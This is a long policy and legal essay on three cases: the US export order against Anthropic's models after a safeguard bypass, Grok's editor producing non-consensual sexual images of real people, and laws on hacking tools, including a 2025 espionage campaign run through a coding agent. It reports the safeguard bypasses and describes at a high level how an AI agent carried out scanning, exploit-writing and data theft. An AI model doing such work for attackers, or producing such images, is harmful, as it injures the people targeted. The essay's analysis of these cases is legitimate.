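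In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their opinion accurately, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

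### The conditions on which access returned

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Under its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

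The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense, because officials could check 100 organisations but not the general public. OpenAI's trusted-access programme applies the same principle by giving approved security testers a model that refuses less.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

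- detect and deal with security risks without waiting for the government to ask;
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones; and
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick warned that he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, the company might be able to obey a similar order without shutting out Americans.

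Only the first condition has much to do with the bypass. The other two tie one company to the government in a continuing relationship, under the threat of another letter. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government certain powerful models up to 30 days before release, but expressly created no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that the scheme is truly voluntary after what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler's testimony supports that doubt. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

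### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, is a catch-all clause. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

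Clauses of this kind normally single out an end use, a user or a country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters about chips and chip-making equipment for China, and that these named the customers that caused concern. The June letter named two models and applied to every foreign person, so a Toronto hospital wanting help with its staff rota came under the same licence requirement as a Russian intelligence agency.

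Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using that fear to justify a requirement that covers every country and end use. The government could fairly answer that an order limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade. A Russian agency could open an account through a front company in Canada, and the host of an online service often knows little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. However, the agency could use a front company in Delaware just as easily, and the letter left American companies free to use both models.

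The first provision does not mention military intelligence, so it fits a worldwide order better, but it has its own procedure. The Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology, and four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had carried out these steps. Kessler later said that is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which licence decisions may need. His statement explains how BIS uses the catch-all clause, but it does not settle whether Lutnick could skip the first provision's steps.

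### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Both provisions concern exports. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives text but not the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

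The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the country, but they also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what "release" means. In 2016 BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Potential access to an item is not enough, and seeing it briefly may not be either. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic releases the model to them.

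BIS's earlier advice on the remote use of software supports this view, and Mayer Brown notes that it was still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The bill is only suggestive evidence that BIS lacked the power, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

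One of the government's possible replies is that the controlled item is the weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights best, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them. Those employees might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Another reply is that a single answer can be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. If a user asks for help with a hacking tool that is on the control list, and the model supplies the missing design, that text could be technology, and the user has plainly received it. This is the government's most promising argument, because it matches what officials feared. But it would cover very few answers. The letter identified the models as the controlled items and did not specify which listed products their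 answers might help someone build. An answer also doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so a ban on all questions looks like a ban on potential access. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to justify the blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. That depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

The government could also point to *distillation*, which means training one model on large numbers of another model's answers. A rival that collects enough answers can reproduce some of the original's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this risk, since it has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation and designed some of Fable's classifiers to detect it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering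 ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it is a much better reason to limit suspicious bulk users than to ban one programmer in Toronto.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exception for published software, but this defence is weaker. Customers could use Fable but not download it or pass it on, and it would be awkward for the company to argue that it had published a model while denying that it had released it to anyone.

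Under the rules in force in June, the critics have the better argument about ordinary answers. The policy researcher Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, goes further, arguing that there was no export to restrict. That claim seems too strong if an answer contains the design of a controlled hacking tool.

### Congress and the Legion LegalTech suit

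Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, did. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asking the court to cancel the order.

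Legion argued that the order exceeded the export statute's limits and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. This second argument looked less promising because that protection is in the sanctions statute behind the Tornado Cash case, and Lutnick relied on a different law.

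No judge ruled on the order, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No ruling therefore prevents the department from sending a similar letter to another developer. That developer would also have a strong reason to negotiate, because a court case can take months and a company whose main product is offline loses customers every day.

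Members of Congress from both parties objected to the procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick twelve questions. These included what evidence he had, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all. Kessler expected more rules on releasing powerful models, but told a Republican critic that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

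A public rule would have answered some of these complaints. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering every model with them. Other developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. But such a rule takes time to write, and officials who believed they faced an urgent threat would still have wanted something faster.

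### Stopping a whole model when the harmful use is unknown

An is-informed letter about the university's server could have stopped one sale to one faculty. In June officials had no suspicious customer and, as far as they have disclosed, no planned attack. They knew that some requests could get past the safeguards, but not who would send them or whose systems the senders would target. Export law let officials restrict who could use the model, but the danger was in what users might ask it to do. As a result, they barred British safety testers and Canadian programmers, while an American criminal would have lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

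A full shutdown is also expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing Fable cost each of 100 million users a dollar a day. An 18-day shutdown would then cost $1.8 billion. If it had a 1% chance of preventing an attack, it would be worthwhile only if the attack would have done more than $180 billion of damage. A restriction that affected one session in 20 would cost $90 million, so with the same chance of preventing the attack, it would be worthwhile if the damage exceeded $9 billion.

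Anthropic could probably have arranged such a narrower restriction within hours, since it already sent some requests to Opus 4.8. It could have sent that model every request to examine code until the new classifier was ready. Many programmers would have been annoyed, but people using Fable for other work would have noticed nothing. The restriction would have dealt with the reported technique, but officials might have rejected it if they feared a much broader bypass. They might not have trusted the classifiers to recognise requests to examine code if somebody found one.

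A regulator choosing between these measures needs a way to judge how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but companies that lose money when a model goes offline shouldn't be the only ones applying them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. According to CyberScoop, Ted Lieu, one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, later co-sponsored a bill that would let the government require developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

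Not knowing the target does not excuse a developer from acting. Anthropic did not know who might misuse Fable, but once it had the Amazon report, it knew that a particular safeguard could fail and could repair it without identifying anyone. If Sacks is right that the company first refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, it bears some responsibility for how blunt the government's response was. Anthropic could repair the safeguard, and the government could reverse its order, because the weights had stayed on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, users could have kept running the old version regardless of what Lutnick wrote.

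## Grok's image editor and photographs of real people

When American officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, they did not know whom anyone might use them against. Six months earlier, users of Grok, another hosted model, had been giving it photographs of real people, mostly women, and asking it to undress them. Each request sent Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, a picture of the target.

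### How the editor worked

Grok is a chatbot with its own account on X, the social network that Musk also controls. On about 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted there. A user could mention Grok's account under a stranger's photograph and type an instruction. xAI's model altered the picture, and Grok's account posted the result as a public reply. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), X also added an "Edit image with Grok" option to pictures. This option opened the Grok app or website, from which users could share the result on X with one click.

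Users of Grok's image editor supply both the photograph and the instruction. Removing a litter bin from a holiday picture does no harm. But when the photograph shows a stranger, that person isn't the one using the editor and may never have accepted the service's terms. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over pictures that Grok allegedly posted beneath a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint, which no court has yet tested. She says that several accounts asked for sexual versions and Grok supplied them, some without the hijab. She also says that when she reported the images, X at first hid them only from her.

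### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate, from the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok made and posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. The CCDH estimated these totals from a sample of images using a statistical model. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a woman suing xAI, gives the sexualised share as 65%, which implies a total of about 4.6 million images. The complaint also cites a *New York Times* review that estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. The two estimates cover different periods and categories.

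The figure for children is uncertain because only about one image in 200 fell into that category. If the sample were 10,000 images, about 50 would be of children, and sampling error alone could put the true total between roughly 17,000 and 29,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). His statement does not contradict the estimate, since a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

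Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had objected. In *Defective by Design?*, Baldocchi reports a theory that the trend began with adult performers who used Grok on pictures of themselves. On the other hand, counts of posts on X leave out anything people made in the Grok app but did not post.

### The restrictions of January 2026

xAI and X tightened the editor in several steps:

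- On about 4 January, according to the companies, xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children.
- On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers.
- On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis.
- By 20 January, the companies say, safeguards of this kind applied worldwide, both on X and on Grok's website.

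Limiting the editor to subscribers can be seen as a safeguard or as a way to profit from abuse. The companies told the Amsterdam court that the limit ended anonymous use, which helps because a host can trace a paying customer more easily. But Grok invited people who had not paid to subscribe "to unlock these features", and Berger Montague argue that xAI was charging for abuse it had previously supplied free. The California court in *Lauria* would have looked for an inflated price or some other stake in the wrongdoing. An X subscription costs the same whatever the subscriber makes, so the price alone proves little. It is more damaging that, according to the complaint, xAI advertised a "spicy" mode, which could produce nudity, as a benefit of its $30-a-month plan.

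Berger Montague also say that requests did not slow down, citing an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on 9 January. CCDH's total works out at about 11,000 sexualised images an hour. If the two figures are comparable, output had fallen by nearly 90%, though 1,500 an hour is still 36,000 a day. The later measures also had gaps. On 16 January *The Guardian* reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X.

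### The Amsterdam judgment

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February 2026 demanding that they stop. The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, after Offlimits had started court proceedings, and "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could make intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children.

In a test on 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok returned a video of him undressing without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits also produced pictures of an invented girl whom it estimated to be about 14, one of them clearly sexualised but not nude. The judge could not establish that this figure was a minor and left open whether the picture was illegal.

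The companies replied that they had repeated the prompts on X and that Grok had refused them. They had not tried prompts that specified an age under 18, because the law forbids it. That is an obstacle for a developer, but the judge noted that without such tests the companies had little basis for saying Grok could not produce such images.

The companies' lawyers had also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge did not dispute this, but in the judgment issued on 26 March considered it inconsistent with the claim that Grok *could not* make sexual images of children, and so a further reason to doubt the safeguards. The judge added that the companies would never have to pay a penalty if they really had made the images impossible.

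This is a fair way to test the companies' word, but it doesn't explain how a developer with good but imperfect filters can comply. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day. A filter that stopped 99.9% of that many requests would still let through 270 a day, and the order makes no allowance for a small failure rate. xAI could be certain of complying if it stopped Grok from editing photographs. Losing that feature would be a much smaller burden than the June export order placed on Anthropic, which lost two models.

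The judge used separate legal grounds for images of real people and images of invented children. A recognisable face is personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires whoever controls the processing of such data to have a lawful basis for it. xAI and X's Irish company name themselves as controllers in their privacy policies. The judge held that undressing someone in an image without their consent breaches the GDPR. An invented child has no personal data, so for those images the judge relied on Dutch tort law, which also covers conduct that violates unwritten social standards. The judge found that making such images easier to produce violated those standards because it plausibly contributed to a climate of abuse, even though no particular child was the target.

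The companies' broadest defence was that the user makes the image and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge avoided most of this argument, although *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the judge as rejecting it. Under the judgment, a court can order a company to stop even if the company denies liability. Because xAI controls what Grok can do, it is the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is also liable for them alongside the users. A court can therefore decide who must prevent future harm without deciding who was to blame for past harm. This approach suits hosted access well, but it would achieve little against a developer who had already given up control.

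The judge ordered xAI to stop producing images that undress people living in the Netherlands unless those people have explicitly consented, and to stop making or distributing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while the violations continue. Each of three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, can afford these penalties. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, reports that the company had set aside more than $350 million for legal disputes of many kinds.

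Offlimits (2026) says the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. That holds unless xAI starts checking, which would be difficult from a photograph alone. The ruling is interim, and a full trial could reach a different result. No appeal appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

### Section 230 and the author of a generated image

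American plaintiffs face an obstacle that Offlimits did not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by *another* content provider. If someone posts a home-made fake nude on X, the victim can usually sue the person who posted it but not X. According to Baldocchi, courts have generally limited deepfake claims to individual offenders for this reason. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

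Section 230 can also protect a company from claims about its own advertising. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a suit in which users accused Google of falsely promoting its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent investment apps. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims, though the plaintiffs may amend them. Other people had made those apps, so whether xAI can use the same defence depends on who made Grok's pictures.

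xAI's case for the user is simple. The user picks the victim, writes the instruction and usually knows that the result is abusive, while the model does nothing until someone calls it. The company says that people who made such images broke its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. In July 2026 xAI also sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. If courts treated every output as the developer's own speech, developers might refuse a great many harmless requests, such as satire about politicians.

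The case against xAI is that its model generates the naked body in the image, while the user supplies only a photograph of a clothed woman and a few words. Berger Montague's complaint also quotes xAI's published system prompt, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless instructed otherwise. A separate safety prompt ruled out child abuse material but, the firm says, did not mention fake images of adult women. According to the complaint, a reporter asked for images of Taylor Swift in August 2025 without requesting nudity, and the "spicy" mode returned topless videos.

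Under Section 230, a user and a company can both be responsible for the same content, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. In a 2008 case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site was partly responsible for users' answers to discriminatory questions because it had required them to answer, but it was not responsible for what they typed in an open comments box. xAI will compare Grok's prompt to that box. The comparison seems weak, because the site displayed the comments as users wrote them, whereas Grok turned a lawful photograph into an unlawful one.

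### Whether Grok is like a pen

During the January outcry, an account friendly to Musk defended Grok by saying that criticism of it was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*.

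The comparison with a pen is right about the user, who is no less guilty because the tool was easy to use. It fits the company badly, because a writer supplies every word that a pen puts on paper and the pen's maker never sees the page. xAI's servers received each photograph and instruction, the company could refuse any of them, and Grok's account published the results. In its suit against the South Carolina man, xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI acts against some abuse and that it can see and do much more than a pen maker can.

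A portrait studio would be a closer comparison. If a customer brought in a stranger's photograph, asked for a nude painting of her and had the studio hang it in the window, most people would blame both the customer and the studio. xAI has one excuse the studio lacks, which is that a painter reads each order and nobody at xAI read most of these requests. That might have excused xAI for the first few days. Once victims and journalists had complained, the company knew what the feature was doing and could have switched it off that day. It could have foreseen the problem even before launch, because it had already sold a mode that made nude images. The excuse is stronger for someone who supplies an open model that another company runs.

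xAI also did not need to know who any of the victims were. Berger Montague list precautions that they say are standard at rival companies: removing sexual material from training data, hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, filtering prompts, writing protective system prompts, and checking finished pictures before users see them. The first two belong to build time and the rest operate at call time. A rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph would have protected people whom xAI had never heard of. It would also have stopped adults from editing pictures of themselves, but that is a small loss compared with the harm.

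### The American lawsuits

Several plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by treating Grok as a defective product. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on this basis in New York in January 2026. As Baldocchi explains, she must show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, after which a jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. She also alleges that Grok promised to stop making sexual images of her and then made many more. If she proves this, xAI can hardly say that it didn't know whom its users had targeted. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms barred her from suing in New York.

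The class action that Berger Montague started in January now has four plaintiffs, and KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes what happened to them. Three are X users who found altered versions of their own photographs in early January. One, a man in New Jersey, had posted a picture of himself without a shirt. The fourth, whom the article does not describe as an X user, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child.

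xAI asked the judge to pause the case and move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The company says the three users accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. Whatever the merits of that argument, it does not fit the fourth plaintiff, whose father was the customer. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, and let the plaintiffs keep their names private. Those rulings leave open whether the images are xAI's own content.

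Other suits are pending, including those that three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore filed in March. In another proposed class action, a survivor of child abuse alleges that xAI used abusive pictures generated by Grok for further training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, the company did more than answer users' requests, because it chose its own training data.

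On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's images, both under consumer-protection law (Stanciuc (2026), *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that SpaceX, X and xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users and saw weak safeguards as "not a failure but a feature" (OPB (2026), *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*). Oregon accuses them of misrepresenting Grok's safety and hiding known risks. Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each violation (Blair and Lewis (2026), *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as one violation each, the maximum would be $250 million.

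These claims concern what the companies said and how they designed Grok, so the states may not have to prove who made any particular picture. The Google ruling suggests a court might see the claims differently. The companies reply that abusers got around the safeguards. That would not be true of users who had Grok undress adults in early January if, as Berger Montague allege, it had no effective safeguard against this at the time. But consumer law mainly protects people who were misled about a product, and many of the people in the photographs never used Grok.

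In January, 35 state attorneys general had raised this problem in a joint letter. They accepted that "bad actors" were involved but said Grok deserved special attention because it made abuse so easy, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Among other things, they wanted X to let every user decide whether Grok could edit their content (DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). That would let some potential targets refuse edits in advance, but it would not help people whose pictures someone else had posted.

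Federal law focuses on users and on removing images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 created criminal penalties for individuals and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up removal procedures, but Baldocchi notes that it provides no damages for victims. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would let victims claim at least $150,000 from individuals who knowingly produce or distribute such images.

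### Regulators in Europe and laws against undressing tools

The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for users' content until it learns that the content is illegal. In December 2025 the EU's highest court held in *Russmedia* that a platform cannot use this protection to escape its duties under the GDPR. The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so before adding Grok's features, and said that the risks "appear to have materialised". The duty to assess and reduce risks applies before anyone uploads a photograph, so X cannot meet it by pointing out that users chose the victims.

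Ireland's data-protection authority began its own investigation in February. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom is investigating under the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for reducing illegal content. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has also asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January.

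Some legislators would rather ban the function than judge each company's precautions. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images* reports that EU governments had proposed adding a ban on undressing tools to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. On the day of the Amsterdam judgment, the European Parliament adopted a position in favour of a ban, but the two sides still had to agree on a text. The wording matters for general-purpose models because a ban on tools made for undressing people would cover a dedicated app but could miss Grok, whose editor has other uses. If the ban instead covered any tool able to undress people, it could include almost every image editor.

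Minnesota already has such a law, the first in the United States according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). Gizmodo reports that companies providing the technology face fines of up to $500,000 each time someone accesses a fake image. If 1,000 people opened one image, its provider could in theory be fined $500 million.

xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. It objects that the definition of nudity includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being, so the law could cover shirtless men, swimwear and satire. Its example is a picture of two well-known politicians, J. B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The objection has some force, since a company facing fines of that size would probably block such pictures too. But it is an argument for a narrower definition, not for leaving providers out of the law altogether.

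Judge Donovan Frank has twice refused to suspend the law while the case continues. On 4 September 2026 he found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional questions complex and has not decided them. Minnesota has asked him to dismiss the case, and ruling on that request will require him to address those questions directly.

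## Hacking tools and AI agents pointed at a target by their user

European governments had to decide how broadly to ban hacking tools 25 years before legislators faced the same question about undressing tools. Clients pay security testers to break into their systems and report weaknesses, and the testers use many of the same programs as criminals. Both groups now use AI agents for much of this work. These agents carry out a task over many steps and choose which programs to run.

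### The Budapest Convention and Britain's section 3A

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, requires countries to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems. The rule applies only if the supplier intends somebody to use the program for one of those crimes. The article exempts tools for the "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Countries may opt out of the rule on programs, but not a similar rule on selling passwords.

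The drafters debated at length which programs to prohibit, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. They considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that. They also rejected covering every program and relying on the supplier's intent alone. Their compromise requires both a criminal design and direct intent. They expected the design test alone to "usually exclude dual-use devices".

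Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to any program or data, whatever it was designed to do. Making or supplying a program is an offence if the person intends it to be used in a computer crime. Supplying one is also an offence if the supplier believes that it is "likely to be used" in such a crime, even if they don't want this to happen. Either offence carries up to two years in prison. Because the belief test doesn't apply to making a program, a developer who writes a port scanner and keeps it private can be guilty only if they intend it to be used in a crime.

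The word "likely" in the section could refer to the program as a whole or to each copy supplied, and the difference matters to anyone who publishes a popular tool. Suppose a developer gives away a million copies of a scanner and expects criminals to use 1% of them. The developer believes that 10,000 copies will help with crimes but that any one copy almost certainly won't, so only the per-copy reading clearly protects the developer.

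### How Germany's constitutional court read section 202c

Section 202c of the German criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose *purpose* is to commit it. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court considered complaints from three people who feared prosecution. One managed a security-testing firm. Another was a Berlin professor who let students download Nmap and similar tools from a website that outsiders could also use. The professor had heard that some students misused the tools. The third was a private user who had Nmap on his computer.

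The court dismissed the complaints because none of the three was at risk. It held that a program's purpose is different from what it can do, so even a program particularly well suited to crime falls outside the section unless its developer made or modified it for crime. That intention must also be apparent from the program itself or from marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. The court noted parallels in copyright and American case law. StreamCast's advertisements to former Napster users would be evidence of such an intention.

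The testing firm's position was different because it also collected real malware from hackers' forums. The court accepted that such programs probably had a criminal purpose, but the firm used them only with its clients' consent and so was not preparing a crime. The result could change if the firm passed malware to people it had no reason to trust. Section 202c requires only that a supplier expects criminal use and accepts it, which the court thought easy to infer when someone posts malware openly on the internet.

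| Law | Which programs it covers | What the supplier must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Must intend a computer crime |
| Britain, section 3A | Any program | Must intend a computer crime or, when supplying, believe that one is likely |
| Germany, section 202c as read in 2009 | Those developed or modified for computer crime, with outward signs of this | Must expect a computer crime and accept it |

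The professor's case shows how much the design test matters. He knew about some misuse, but the German court didn't have to decide whether he had accepted it, because Nmap was not a forbidden program. A British court would have to consider what he believed his students would do.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The court avoided this problem by looking at the developer's purpose instead. Its approach lets a developer with criminal plans escape section 202c by writing a neutral-looking scanner and not revealing those plans. That gap is acceptable because the approach also lets honest developers publish, and prosecutors can still charge anyone who helps with a particular break-in.

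A company that sells a general coding agent would easily pass the German test, because it designed the agent to write software. It is harder to say what the company should do once it can see a customer using the agent to break into other people's systems.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The agent then did 80 to 90% of the practical work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic confirmed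 that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

The operators made the most important decisions themselves. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source testing programs, including network scanners. Someone who runs a port scanner by hand types in the address, but in this campaign a person named an organisation, and the agent found its systems and ran the tools against them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls the agent's freedom to choose the means "solution autonomy" and says that only the human user has "goal autonomy". The operators still chose the victim, so leaving many of the parameters to the agent does not reduce their guilt.

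The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of this activity, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far faster than people can type. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, shared information with the authorities, and improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse.

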